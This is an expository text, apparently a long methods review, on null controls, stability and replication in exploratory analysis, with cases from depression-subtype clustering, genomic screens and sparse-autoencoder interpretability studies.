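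Now suppose half the points are spread evenly over the first 10 centimetres of the line and the other half over the last 10. The table gives W divided by the number of points, in square metres.

| Clusters | Real data | Reference data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2033 | 0.0833 | −0.89 |
| 2 | 0.0008 | 0.0208 | 3.22 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 0.0093 | 2.88 |

W falls with every added cluster, but the gap is largest at two, the correct number. For the evenly spread points, the real and reference data are alike, so the gap is about zero for every k and the rule returns a single cluster. The silhouette can never select a single cluster, because it needs a second one for comparison.

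The uniform distribution is a cautious reference for data with one variable. Tibshirani and colleagues proved that, among a broad class of single-peaked distributions, none loses a larger share of its variance than the uniform when split into k clusters. For example, a bell curve split at its mean loses 64 percent of its variance, while a uniform distribution loses 75 percent. With two or more variables, no reference is the most cautious in all cases. If two variables are strongly correlated, the real points lie in a narrow band while the reference points fill a whole rectangle, so the reference is a poor model of the same data without clusters. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore offer a second version that draws the reference points from a box aligned with the data's main directions of spread.

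### Four subtypes of depression

In 2017 Andrew Drysdale and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that depression has four subtypes, which doctors could tell apart with a brain scan. The subtypes also predicted which patients would respond to transcranial magnetic stimulation, a treatment with magnetic pulses. The analysis of 220 patients went as follows:

1. A scanner recorded each patient's brain activity at rest. The correlations between pairs of brain regions gave about 35,000 measures of connectivity per patient.
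2. The researchers kept fewer than 200 of these, the ones that correlated most strongly with any of 17 symptom ratings.
3. Canonical correlation analysis found a weighted sum of connections and a weighted sum of symptoms that correlated with each other as highly as possible, and then a second such pair.
4. Hierarchical clustering grouped the patients by their two connectivity sums. The Calinski–Harabasz index was highest for four clusters.

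In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019) repeated this procedure on 187 Dutch patients with depression, anxiety or both. They kept 150 of 37,675 connections. The two canonical correlations were 0.99 and 0.97, higher than the original study's 0.95 and 0.91, and both the Calinski–Harabasz index and the silhouette were highest for three clusters. Without further tests, these results would have looked like strong support for brain-based subtypes, with some doubt about their number.

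Dinga and colleagues then ran null controls for both results. For the correlations, they shuffled the symptom ratings among the patients 1,999 times, so that each brain scan was paired with another patient's symptoms. After each shuffle, they repeated the selection of connections and the canonical correlation analysis. The shuffled data often gave correlations as high as the real data did (p = 0.64 for the first pair). The conventional formula gave p < 0.0001 because it doesn't account for the earlier selection of connections.

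Chance can produce correlations this high. If we use 150 random variables to predict a single symptom in 187 patients, they will explain on average 150/186, or 81 percent, of its variance, a correlation of about 0.90. Canonical correlation analysis can raise this further because it also chooses weights for the 17 symptoms, and step 2 had already picked the connections that best matched the symptoms. When Dinga and colleagues tested the weights on patients they had left out of the fitting, the average correlations were 0.07 and −0.07.

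Dinga and colleagues tested the clusters against the null hypothesis that the patients formed one continuous cloud. They repeatedly drew 187 points from a single two-dimensional Gaussian with the same variances and covariance as the real data, clustered them and recorded the best index values. Values as high as the real ones were common, with p = 0.45 for the Calinski–Harabasz index and p = 0.19 for the silhouette. Drysdale and colleagues had not run such a test. Some number of clusters always has the highest index, so the four-cluster maximum in their data is weak evidence for four subtypes.

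Depression may still have subtypes despite these results. A test on 187 people could miss real groups, and the two samples differed considerably. Drysdale's patients were in an active episode of depression that had resisted treatment. In the Dutch sample, a quarter had an anxiety disorder without depression, and 30 percent were not actively depressed when scanned. The Dutch patients also rated their own symptoms, whereas clinicians rated the symptoms in the original study. Dinga and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they excluded the patients with anxiety alone, but they don't regard their study as a direct replication. Their criticism of the method depends less on the sample, because the shuffled and simulated data show that the procedure gives impressive results even when there is nothing to find.

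The original study also had evidence that a null control on other patients cannot refute. Drysdale and colleagues assigned 92 further patients to the four subtypes by their brain scans alone, and the symptom profiles resembled those of the first group. Dinga and colleagues accept this as indirect evidence of a real link between connectivity and symptoms. Logan Grosenick and others from the original team responded that regularisation, which penalises large weights, raised the correlation in new patients from a median near 0 to 0.85. Dinga and colleagues replied that this left open whether the original weights and clusters could be reproduced.

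Connectivity and symptoms can be linked without subtypes if patients vary continuously along both. Dinga and colleagues argue that the continuous scores would then be more useful to doctors than the subtypes. With subtypes, a tiny difference in a brain scan can put a patient in a different group and change the predicted chance of responding to treatment from 80 to 20 percent.

### Testing clusters on the data that produced them

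An ordinary significance test can't replace simulated null data for confirming clusters, because it assumes that someone formed the groups without looking at the values. If a clustering algorithm cuts 100 evenly spread points on the one-metre line in the middle, the halves have means of 0.25 and 0.75, and a t-test of the difference gives t ≈ 17, with a p-value far below one in a billion. The difference was certain to be large because the algorithm put the low values in one group and the high values in the other.

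Splitting the data doesn't solve this problem by itself. Suppose the analyst clusters half of the points, assigns each remaining point to the nearer cluster and runs the t-test on those. The assignment again sorts the points by the values the test compares. Comparing the groups on a variable that played no part in the clustering, such as response to treatment, avoids the circularity. But groups made by cutting up a continuous trait could pass that test too, so passing it can show that the groups are informative, but not that they are separate.

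Lucy Gao, Jacob Bien and Daniela Witten developed a remedy called selective inference for clustering, which they published in 2022. It changes the question behind the p-value:

p = P(difference between means ≥ observed difference | the algorithm returns these two clusters)

The condition after the vertical bar accounts for the algorithm's choice of clusters. To calculate p, the method moves the two clusters closer together or further apart along the line through their means and leaves the rest of the data unchanged. It then finds the distances at which the algorithm would still return the same two clusters. If the true means are equal and the noise is Gaussian, the distance between the observed means follows a known distribution, which the method restricts to those distances. The p-value is the share of the restricted distribution at or beyond the observed distance. When the algorithm cuts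 an evenly spread line of points in the middle, the means of the two halves are always about 0.5 apart, so a distance of 0.5 is no longer surprising.

The method assumes that the noise has the same variance in every direction and that the analyst knows this variance. In practice the analyst has to estimate it, and if real clusters inflate the estimate, the test is less likely to find them. The test also compares only the means of two clusters, so rejecting the null hypothesis doesn't show that there is a gap between them.

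Isabella Grabski, Kelly Street and Rafael Irizarry (2023) built a test for single-cell genomics, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell and treat clusters of cells as possible cell types. Common programs return more clusters when the user raises a resolution setting, but don't test whether the extra ones could be noise. Grabski and colleagues build a tree of clusters and work down from the top. At each fork, they fit a model of a single cell population to all the cells below it, simulate new cells from this model and split them with the same algorithm. They keep the fork only if the real split is clearly better than the simulated ones, and they correct for the number of forks tested. The method resembles Dinga and colleagues' test with a single Gaussian, but it uses a model suited to gene counts and tests each fork separately.

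### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

A language model starts with random weights, before it has learned anything about language. An SAE trained on its activations at that stage can't find concepts that the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used this as a null control. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on altered versions of the same models:

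- **Initial weights.** The network as it was before training.
- **Randomised weights.** The trained network with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance. In one version, the researchers kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the input.
- **Noise as input.** The trained network, but with a new random vector every time a token occurs, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

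For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents. The same model then used each description to predict whether marked tokens in text passages activate the latent. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while those for noise input were close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also fairly similar for trained and random networks.

In the smallest models, however, the random networks had lower interpretation scores than the trained ones, and earlier work on a one-layer model had also found a clear difference. The score's ability to tell trained networks from random ones therefore depends on the model.

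A random network can have interpretable latents partly because it preserves much of the structure of its input. Suppose an input vector x is a sum of a few components out of many, so that x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. If a layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is Wx = (WD)z. This changes the components' directions but leaves the sparse list z the same, whether W is trained or random. An SAE may therefore recover a latent for the token "cat" from either kind of network. Heap and colleagues also found, in small experiments, that random networks could make even unstructured input easier to reconstruct from a few latents. They leave open which effect is more important.

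The random network is therefore a control for what training adds, but its activations still contain real structure from the text. The noise-input control removes that structure, which explains why the scores drop sharply there. A latent for "cat" in a random network is a correct finding about the activations, but reporting it as something the model learned would be a mistake.

Heap and colleagues looked for differences that the interpretation scores miss by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. They used the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token i. A latent active on a single token has an entropy of zero. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if latents there respond to more abstract patterns. In random networks it stayed lower, so most latents were tied to one or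 a few tokens. The interpretation score doesn't measure this difference, because a latent for the word "cat" is at least as easy to describe and predict as one for an abstract idea.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes comparison with randomised weights as a standard test for interpretability methods. Its title refers to an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and an analysis without correction for thousands of comparisons found "brain activity". A finding on the trained network passes the test if it is stronger than what the same method finds on many randomised copies. When applied to probing, the test eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced the size of other effects. The paper still calls this a low bar, since a method can pass and give a wrong account of the trained network.

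### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. (They also tested SAEs on synthetic data, where good reconstruction often came with poor recovery of the true directions.) They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent's direction stays at its random starting value, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
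- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can change a little, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or more.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine which inputs activate a latent stay random. The SAE learns only the activation threshold and the directions.

The baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on all three tests: 0.87 against 0.90 on automatic interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. In the editing test, the experimenter might transfer latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at leaving others unchanged.

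However, these figures use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on all of them. The table shows averages over three training runs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 latents active per token. Probing used the single best latent for each concept, and guessing would score 0.5.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
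| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder did well at probing but badly at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder had the opposite pattern. Korznikov and colleagues compared a trained SAE with a frozen one 30 times for each measure, across all layers, models and types of SAE. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, in 21 for probing and in 20 for editing. "Nearly match" fairly describes the best baselines, but a trained SAE usually has some advantage.

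Some of the other editing results are weak evidence about whether training an SAE helps. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0 for altering the chosen fact and about 1 for preserving the rest, which averages to about 0.5. Every SAE, trained or untrained, scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on a later layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B. They may have scored alike because none of them could do the task.

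The part of the SAE that each test uses also matters. Automatic interpretation and probing depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Chanin calls probing an "encoder-only metric". When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn, although its activations have to suit random directions. The frozen encoder is therefore the stricter null control for these two tests, and it did worse. Only about 30 percent of its latents had interpretation scores above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5. Its probing score was still well above chance, perhaps because a dictionary of 73,728 random latents will contain some that happen to correlate with a given concept.

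The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A latent that starts at a right angle to a useful direction can move until its cosine similarity with that direction is 0.6 and still satisfy the limit, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of this model's activations typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting direction has practically no chance of having a similarity of 0.8 or more with any given feature. This rules out close alignment with an arbitrary feature, but latents can still learn a good deal.

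They did test tighter limits. At a minimum similarity of 0.95, a latent that starts at a right angle to a useful direction can reach a similarity of only 0.31 with it. Explained variance dropped to 0.69, but the probing score was still 0.64 and the editing score 0.68. The editing result is the hardest to dismiss, because editing does use the directions, and a dictionary whose directions had to stay this close to random ones performed almost as well as the trained SAE.

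### Measures that separate trained from random

If a score is as high for a null control as for a trained SAE, a high score is not evidence that the SAE learned anything meaningful. Suppose 90 percent of good SAEs and 80 percent of random ones score above 0.85. A score above 0.85 then multiplies the odds that an SAE is good by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Similar scores also don't prove that the good SAE is no better than the random one, since the test may be unable to detect the difference. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and Heap and colleagues make the same reservation.

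Noise in the tests is another reason for caution. Chanin estimates that two single runs of the probing test with one latent must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder was 0.029. Averaging over three runs reduces the noise, but an advantage this small is still hard to detect with five datasets. The larger probing test, with 113 tasks, would better show whether the advantage is real.

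Other measures do distinguish trained networks from random ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with different random seeds on GPT-2 and on a copy of it with random weights. On the trained network, a large share of latents reappeared in nearly every run. On the random network, this share collapsed, even though automatic interpretation could still give high scores. This result and the entropy results of Heap and colleagues make it implausible that SAEs find only the structure already present in a random network.

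Two later studies compared trained SAEs with random directions on practical tasks. *SAE-Audit* (2026) looked for latents that detect attributes of clinical trials. For each attribute, it chose the best latent on half of the trials and tested it on the other half. The average F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.40 for SAE latents, 0.22 for random directions and 0.14 for the network's own neurons. SAE latents scored above 0.5 on 58 attributes, and random directions did so on 19.

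The same study found a much smaller difference when a classifier could combine many latents. A classifier predicting whether a trial would be completed was 1.8 percentage points more accurate with the SAE than with the random dictionary (uncertainty range −1.2 to 4.9). Many random directions together can preserve most of the information in the activations, even if few of them individually match a concept. The SAE's advantage in single latents is more relevant to exploration, because a person reads candidates one at a time.

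*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used latents to match corresponding symbols in different collections, including libraries of formal mathematics. One control was a random encoder that also had 131,072 latents, with almost the same average number active per token. On two of the mathematical libraries, Metamath and HOL Light, no control came within 0.1 of the SAE's score on a scale from 0 to 1. The random encoder was an imperfect match for the SAE, since 11 percent of its latents were never active in the sample used to calibrate it. Even so, the result is evidence that having many sparse latents is not enough for this task.

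Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new kind of SAE train all three frozen baselines on the same data and report the difference for each measure separately. Each SAE in their study took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so three baselines add about 36 hours. That seems like little extra computing time for learning that a score of 0.90 is only 0.03 above a partly random dictionary's score.

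### Controls for individual latents

A comparison of averages shows whether an SAE as a whole does better than a null control, but users want to know which latents to trust. If a researcher tests 10,000 latents for a correlation with some property of the text at p < 0.05, about 500 can pass by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives each latent its own null control.

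A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent that has the same correlations with the other latents as the original does. The researcher generates it without looking at the property of interest, so it can have no connection of its own with that property. A model then tries to predict the property from the originals and the copies together. Each latent's score is positive if the original was more useful than its copy and negative if the copy was more useful. For a latent with no real connection to the property, both results are equally likely, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. If 40 latents score above some threshold t and 3 score below −t, the estimated false discovery rate is (1 + 3)/40, or 10 percent. The researcher uses the lowest t that keeps this estimate within the chosen rate.

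The guarantee depends on how well the copies reproduce the correlations among the latents, and those correlations are difficult to reproduce when there are thousands of latents that are usually zero. It also covers only a latent's connection with a property someone has already named, and can't show that the latent is a unit of the network's computation.

*What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) uses null controls in a search for latents that reflect learned physics. The network it studies classifies jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. One control is an SAE trained on the same network with random weights. For the other, the researchers shuffled each of the 128 numbers in the activations independently across particles, which preserved each number's distribution but removed the relations between numbers.

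As with language models, standard quality scores did not distinguish the trained network from these controls. The researchers therefore tested whether changing an individual latent affects the network's output, whether the latent follows a known physical quantity, and whether it reappears with other random seeds. They compared the results with those from both controls and limited the false discovery rate across all the latents tested.

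## Repeating the analysis: stability and replication

An exploratory result that disappears when someone repeats the analysis is a poor basis for further work. Researchers can repeat an analysis on the same data, changing only things that should not matter, such as the random seed or the exact sample. They call agreement between such runs stability. They can also repeat the analysis on new data, as Tukey required for confirmation.

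### Repeating a cluster analysis

To measure resampling stability, an analyst draws two random subsamples, clusters each one and compares the two groupings on the objects that appear in both. Wycik, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)*, make the comparison with the adjusted Rand index (ARI). They repeat the procedure many times and average the results for every algorithm and number of clusters under consideration.

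Prediction strength, which Robert Tibshirani and Guenther Walther introduced in 2005, tests whether clusters from one half of the data predict those in the other half:

1. Split the data into a training half and a test half, and cluster each into k groups.
2. Assign every test object to the nearest centre of a training cluster.
3. For each test cluster, calculate the share of pairs of its members that the training centres also put together.
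4. Take the lowest of these shares, and average it over several random splits.

Suppose a test cluster has ten members, eight of them nearest to one training centre and two nearest to another. Of the 45 pairs, 28 + 1 = 29 stay together, a share of 0.64. Prediction strength is the lowest such share across the test clusters, and analysts usually choose the largest k for which it is above 0.8 or 0.9. One unreliable cluster is therefore enough to rule out a grouping. Wycik and colleagues use a similar test that assigns points with a classifier instead of by nearest centre, so the clusters need not be round.

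Consensus clustering, which Stefano Monti and colleagues proposed in 2003 for genomic data, runs an algorithm on many subsamples and records how often each pair of objects ends up together:

Mᵢⱼ = (runs in which i and j share a cluster) / (runs that include both i and j)

If the groups are stable, nearly all entries of M are close to 0 or 1, and a plot of the matrix with the objects sorted by cluster shows solid blocks. The analyst clusters M itself to get the final groups. *Fast and interpretable consensus clustering via minipatch learning* reports that the method is slow on large datasets and sensitive to irrelevant variables.

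All three procedures can work with a single dataset. For checks on new data, *Validation of cluster analysis results on validation data* (Ullmann, Hennig and Boulesteix, 2022) provides a framework that distinguishes two kinds of validation. In result-based validation, the analyst keeps the clusters from the first dataset and assigns each new object to one of them. In method-based validation, the analyst keeps only the procedure and clusters the new data from scratch. In both cases, the analyst has to decide which property should recur, such as the value of an internal index or an association with survival.

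Drysdale and colleagues used result-based validation when they assigned 92 further patients to their four subtypes of depression. Dinga and colleagues instead repeated the method on other patients. Assigning new patients to four existing subtypes produces at most four groups whatever the data look like, so it cannot show that four is the right number. Clustering the new data from scratch can at least produce a different number.

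### Stable groups in data without clusters

A grouping that changes with every subsample is hard to trust, but a stable one may still be wrong. In 2006 Shai Ben-David, Ulrike von Luxburg and Dávid Pál analysed stability in large samples for algorithms that find the best grouping under an objective such as the k-means distance. They showed that large samples lead to nearly the same result when a single grouping is best, but to unstable results when several are equally good, because chance differences between samples then determine which one the algorithm picks. Neither outcome depends on whether the data contain the number of clusters the algorithm was told to find.

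Suppose three tight clusters of equal size lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3 metres. With k = 2, k-means joins the first two every time, so the result is stable even though the number of clusters is wrong. If we move the third cluster to 2 metres, the middle one can join either neighbour equally well, so the result becomes unstable, although the data still have three clear clusters. Points spread evenly along a line have only one best division into k pieces, so with enough points the result is stable for every k.

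This theory applies to very large samples and algorithms that always find the optimum. Ohad Shamir and Naftali Tishby later showed that how fast instability shrinks as samples grow can still carry information about the number of clusters. A high stability score alone doesn't provide that information.

In 2014, Yasin Șenbabaoğlu, George Michailidis and Jun Li found the same weakness in consensus clustering. When they ran it on random data with a single peak, it divided the data into however many clusters they requested and made the divisions look stable. When the data did have known clusters, the usual ways of reading their number from the output performed poorly. The researchers proposed a better summary, the proportion of pairs whose entry in M is neither close to 0 nor close to 1.

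The overlap between subsamples probably contributes to such false stability. If each run draws 80 percent of the objects, two runs share 80 percent of their members on average. When the cloud of points is longer in one direction than in others, the algorithm cuts it at nearly the same place each time. A null control on simulated data without clusters would show how much stability arises this way.

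A stable grouping can also be hard to interpret. *Immunoproteomic insights into inflammatory diseases of the critically endangered black rhinoceros* reports that consensus clustering reproducibly divided 80 samples into groups of 44 and 36 based on their proteins. The groups were not significantly associated with subspecies, sex, age class or health. They may reflect biology that nobody recorded, or the clustering may have divided continuous variation into two groups.

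### Six stable subtypings of depression

Hannon, Jarukasemkit and colleagues (2025) applied six published methods of finding depression subtypes to the same 2,276 people with depression from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Two methods used symptoms, two used brain structure and two used brain activity. When they resampled the participants, each method produced fairly consistent subtypes, with an ARI between 0.36 and 0.89. Most also did better than null data. Yet the average ARI between different methods was 0.006, so knowing a patient's subtype under one method gave almost no information about their subtype under another.

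The choice of input data caused most of the disagreement. The mean ARI was 0.005 across different sets of measurements and 0.23 across different algorithms. People may divide one way by symptoms and another way by brain structure. Most of the subtypings were related to relevant characteristics within their own kind of data, so they weren't necessarily meaningless. But a researcher who had used only one method would have had good evidence of stable subtypes and no sign that other equally stable ones existed. Hannon and colleagues suggest that this is why separate studies report strong evidence for subtypes but rarely agree on them.

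Clustering the same data by different methods can give very different results. Beijers, van Loo and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating data-driven biological subtypes of psychiatric disorders using specification-curve analysis*, clustered 688 patients with depression by 31 substances in their blood, using 1,200 combinations of algorithm, distance measure and index for choosing the number of clusters. Once the researchers had removed tiny groups, three of the hierarchical algorithms never found more than one cluster, while k-means found a single cluster in only 5 of 150 analyses. The two most common two-cluster solutions agreed on only 56.8 percent of the patients. The minimum possible agreement is 50 percent, because the cluster names can be swapped to get the best match.

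Beijers and colleagues also ran all 1,200 analyses on 500 datasets whose variables they had made independent. No number of clusters appeared more often in the real data than in these datasets. In simulated data that did contain clusters, most analyses found the correct number, although noise and larger numbers of clusters made this harder. Agreement between many reasonable methods is therefore stronger evidence than the stability of one method's results.

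### Overlap between genomic screens

Genomic screens are easier to check against each other because genes have the same names in every experiment, so two laboratories can compare their lists of hits directly. In 2008 three teams published RNA interference screens for human genes that HIV needs to replicate, each with a few hundred hits. Frederic Bushman and colleagues compared the lists in 2009 and found that any two overlapped by less than 7 percent.

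To judge such a figure, we need to know how many genes two unrelated lists would share. Suppose each of two screens reports 300 of 20,000 genes. A gene on the first list has a chance of 300/20,000, or 1.5 percent, of also being on the second, so the expected overlap is

300 × 300 / 20,000 = 4.5 genes

The two lists would share ten or more genes by chance less than 2 percent of the time. If they shared 18 genes, or 6 percent of their hits, the overlap would be four times the chance level, but 94 percent of the hits on each list would not appear on the other.

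The unsupported hits may still be correct. Suppose two screens each find a random 30 percent of the genes HIV needs. Even with no false hits, each list would share only about 30 percent of its hits with the other. If half of each list were false, it would share about 15 percent. Bushman and colleagues attributed the poor overlap partly to experimental noise, different time points and different rules for selecting hits. Off-target effects, in which an RNA molecule suppresses genes other than its intended target, are another cause.

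Two large CRISPR datasets agreed much better. Joshua Dempster and colleagues (2019) compared screens by the Broad Institute and the Sanger Institute for genes that cancer cells need to survive, using the 147 cell lines that both had screened. The results agreed closely, both for genes that most cells need and for genes that only some need, although the institutes had used different guide RNAs and let the cells grow for different lengths of time. Follow-up experiments at both institutes identified these two differences as the main causes of the remaining disagreement.

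Newer technology only partly explains the contrast with the HIV screens. Cell death is a strong signal, and many genes are essential in almost every cell line, which makes agreement easier. Dempster and colleagues also compared both scores for all genes and lists of hits. A gene that falls just above the threshold in one screen and just below it in the other counts as a disagreement between lists, even if its two scores are almost the same.

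### Estimating what remains unfound

The overlap between two screens can also provide an estimate of how many genes both have missed. Ecologists use the same idea to count fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and check what share of a second catch has marks. If the two catches contain n₁ and n₂ fish, and m fish are in both, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m

If two screens each list 300 genes and have 30 in common, the capture–recapture estimate of the total number of genes to be found is 300 × 300 / 30 = 3,000. Together the screens have found 570 different genes, so about 2,430 remain. The estimate assumes that every hit is real, both screens draw from the same set of genes, all these genes are equally easy to find, and being found in one screen does not make a gene more likely to be found in the other.

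False hits make the estimate too high. If half of each list is false, each screen has found only 150 real genes. False hits seldom coincide, so nearly all of the 30 shared genes are real, and the estimate drops to about 150 × 150 / 30 = 750. The estimate is too low when some genes are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 2,200 real genes, and each screen finds 90 percent of the 100 easiest and 10 percent of the rest. Each list again has 300 genes, but the lists share 81 + 21 = 102, so the formula gives only 882. Reagents with the same side effects would also lower the estimate, because the screens would share false hits.

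Geneticists faced this problem long before genome-wide screens. In the late 1970s Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus gave fruit flies a chemical that causes mutations and looked for embryos with abnormal body patterns. They wanted to reach saturation, the point at which new mutants almost always fall in genes the screen has already found. In 1984 their team reported that 272 mutants with abnormal patterns had identified 61 genes on the second chromosome, 48 of them through several mutants and 13 through only one.

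How many genes had they missed? *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the chance that one of K equally common types is still unseen after n draws:

(1 − 1/K)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/K)

With K = 62 and n = 272, this is 0.012, so the screen should have missed less than one gene. But under the same assumption, only about three genes should have had a single mutant, and 13 did. Some genes evidently mutate less easily than others, so the screen may have missed more genes than the formula implies.

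Irving Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, used these rare cases to estimate the chance that the next draw will be a new type, without assuming that all types are equally common. The chance is roughly the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of draws. For the flies this is 13/272, or about 5 percent. *The Statistical Compass* describes how Efron and Thisted applied the same kind of reasoning to Shakespeare's vocabulary, treating words as species. Researchers can also plot the number of types found against the number of draws. When this species accumulation curve flattens, few types probably remain to be found. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) describes how such curves are used in sequencing to help assess how many different molecules a sample contains.

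### Matching latents between runs

The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so researchers have to match latents between two SAEs before they can measure overlap. They usually compare the latents' directions by cosine similarity and use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, do this twice, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder weights. They count a latent as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7.

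Other studies use looser measures. In addition to the strict criterion, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average similarity of each latent to its closest counterpart and the share of latents for which that similarity exceeds 0.7. Under the looser measures, several latents can have the same counterpart. This seems to matter little in practice, since Gerasimov and colleagues found nearly the same set of matched latents whether or not they required one-to-one pairs. The choice between an average and a share matters more, because an average similarity of 0.5 could mean that half the latents match perfectly and the rest not at all, or that all of them match poorly.

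Matching also needs a chance level, like the 4.5 genes. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of SAEs on networks that solve physics equations, estimates it by matching two random dictionaries of the same size. If each dictionary has 2,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, a direction's closest counterpart in the other typically has a similarity of only about 0.12, so chance can't explain matches above 0.7.

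Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. The two SAEs shared 42 percent of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents, the overlap was 30 percent. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active latents per token reduced it.

SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty had more latents in common with each other than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies had reported overlap of over 90 percent for small SAEs of this kind on GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern. With about 60 latents active per token, only 0.3 percent of the latents in an SAE with a penalty almost never reappeared in other runs, compared with 10 percent in a TopK SAE. But the SAE with the penalty explained less of the variance, 83 percent compared with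 89 percent.

### Making sparse autoencoders more stable

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tried to get stability without this drawback in *Archetypal SAE* by tying the directions to the data. They ran k-means on the activations of an image model and kept 32,000 cluster centres. Each latent's direction must be a weighted average of these centres, with non-negative weights that sum to one. In the relaxed version, a direction may also deviate slightly from this average. The table compares methods on the image model DINOv2. Stability is the average cosine similarity of matched directions over four runs. Convex matrix factorisation is an older method that also builds its directions from data points.

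| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 90% | 0.54 |
| SAE with sparsity penalty | 84% | 0.71 |
| Convex matrix factorisation | 55% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89% | 0.93 |

Some of this stability may come from the starting point. In the code that Fel and colleagues print, every direction starts at one of the k-means centres, with no random element. If the four runs used the same centres, they also started from the same directions. An SAE whose decoder stayed frozen at the same random directions in every run would have a perfect stability of 1 without having learned any directions. A new design that raises stability therefore needs support from other tests, which Fel and colleagues also ran.

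*Aligned Training* (2026) uses a different constraint, requiring the encoder and decoder weights of each latent to have a dot product of one. In an ordinary SAE, these weights can change independently, which gives training more ways to arrive at different dictionaries.

### Changing the training data

Two studies from October 2026 varied the data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B. "Same partner" means that a latent is paired with the same latent in the reference SAE whether the pairing uses encoders or decoders, and "shared" means that both similarities are also at least 0.7. The ReLU SAE uses a sparsity penalty, and BatchTopK is a variant of TopK.

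| Training tokens | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference with 5 million tokens, and closer with 25 million. A developer who tracked only reconstruction error could therefore stop training while most latents were still far from their final directions. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility separately when drawing conclusions about individual latents.

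The "same partner" figures are probably too high. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs. With many thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights. In one of these pairs, the directions are almost unrelated, and one latent is described as responding to the word "average" and the other to mathematical formatting. These two latents may have been matched mainly because the SAEs shared a starting point.

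Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about stability. They assume that a network builds its representations from a fixed set of features, of which only a few are active on any input. They then prove that an SAE too small to hold all the features will still recover the most common ones, provided that its loss is near the optimum and its sparsity is suitable. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active. With the features sorted from most to least common, an SAE with m latents recovers feature i if

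pᵢ ≥ C · (pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … )

where C is a constant. The sum covers all the features that would not fit in the SAE even if it held the m most common ones. A feature has to be common compared with all of these together.

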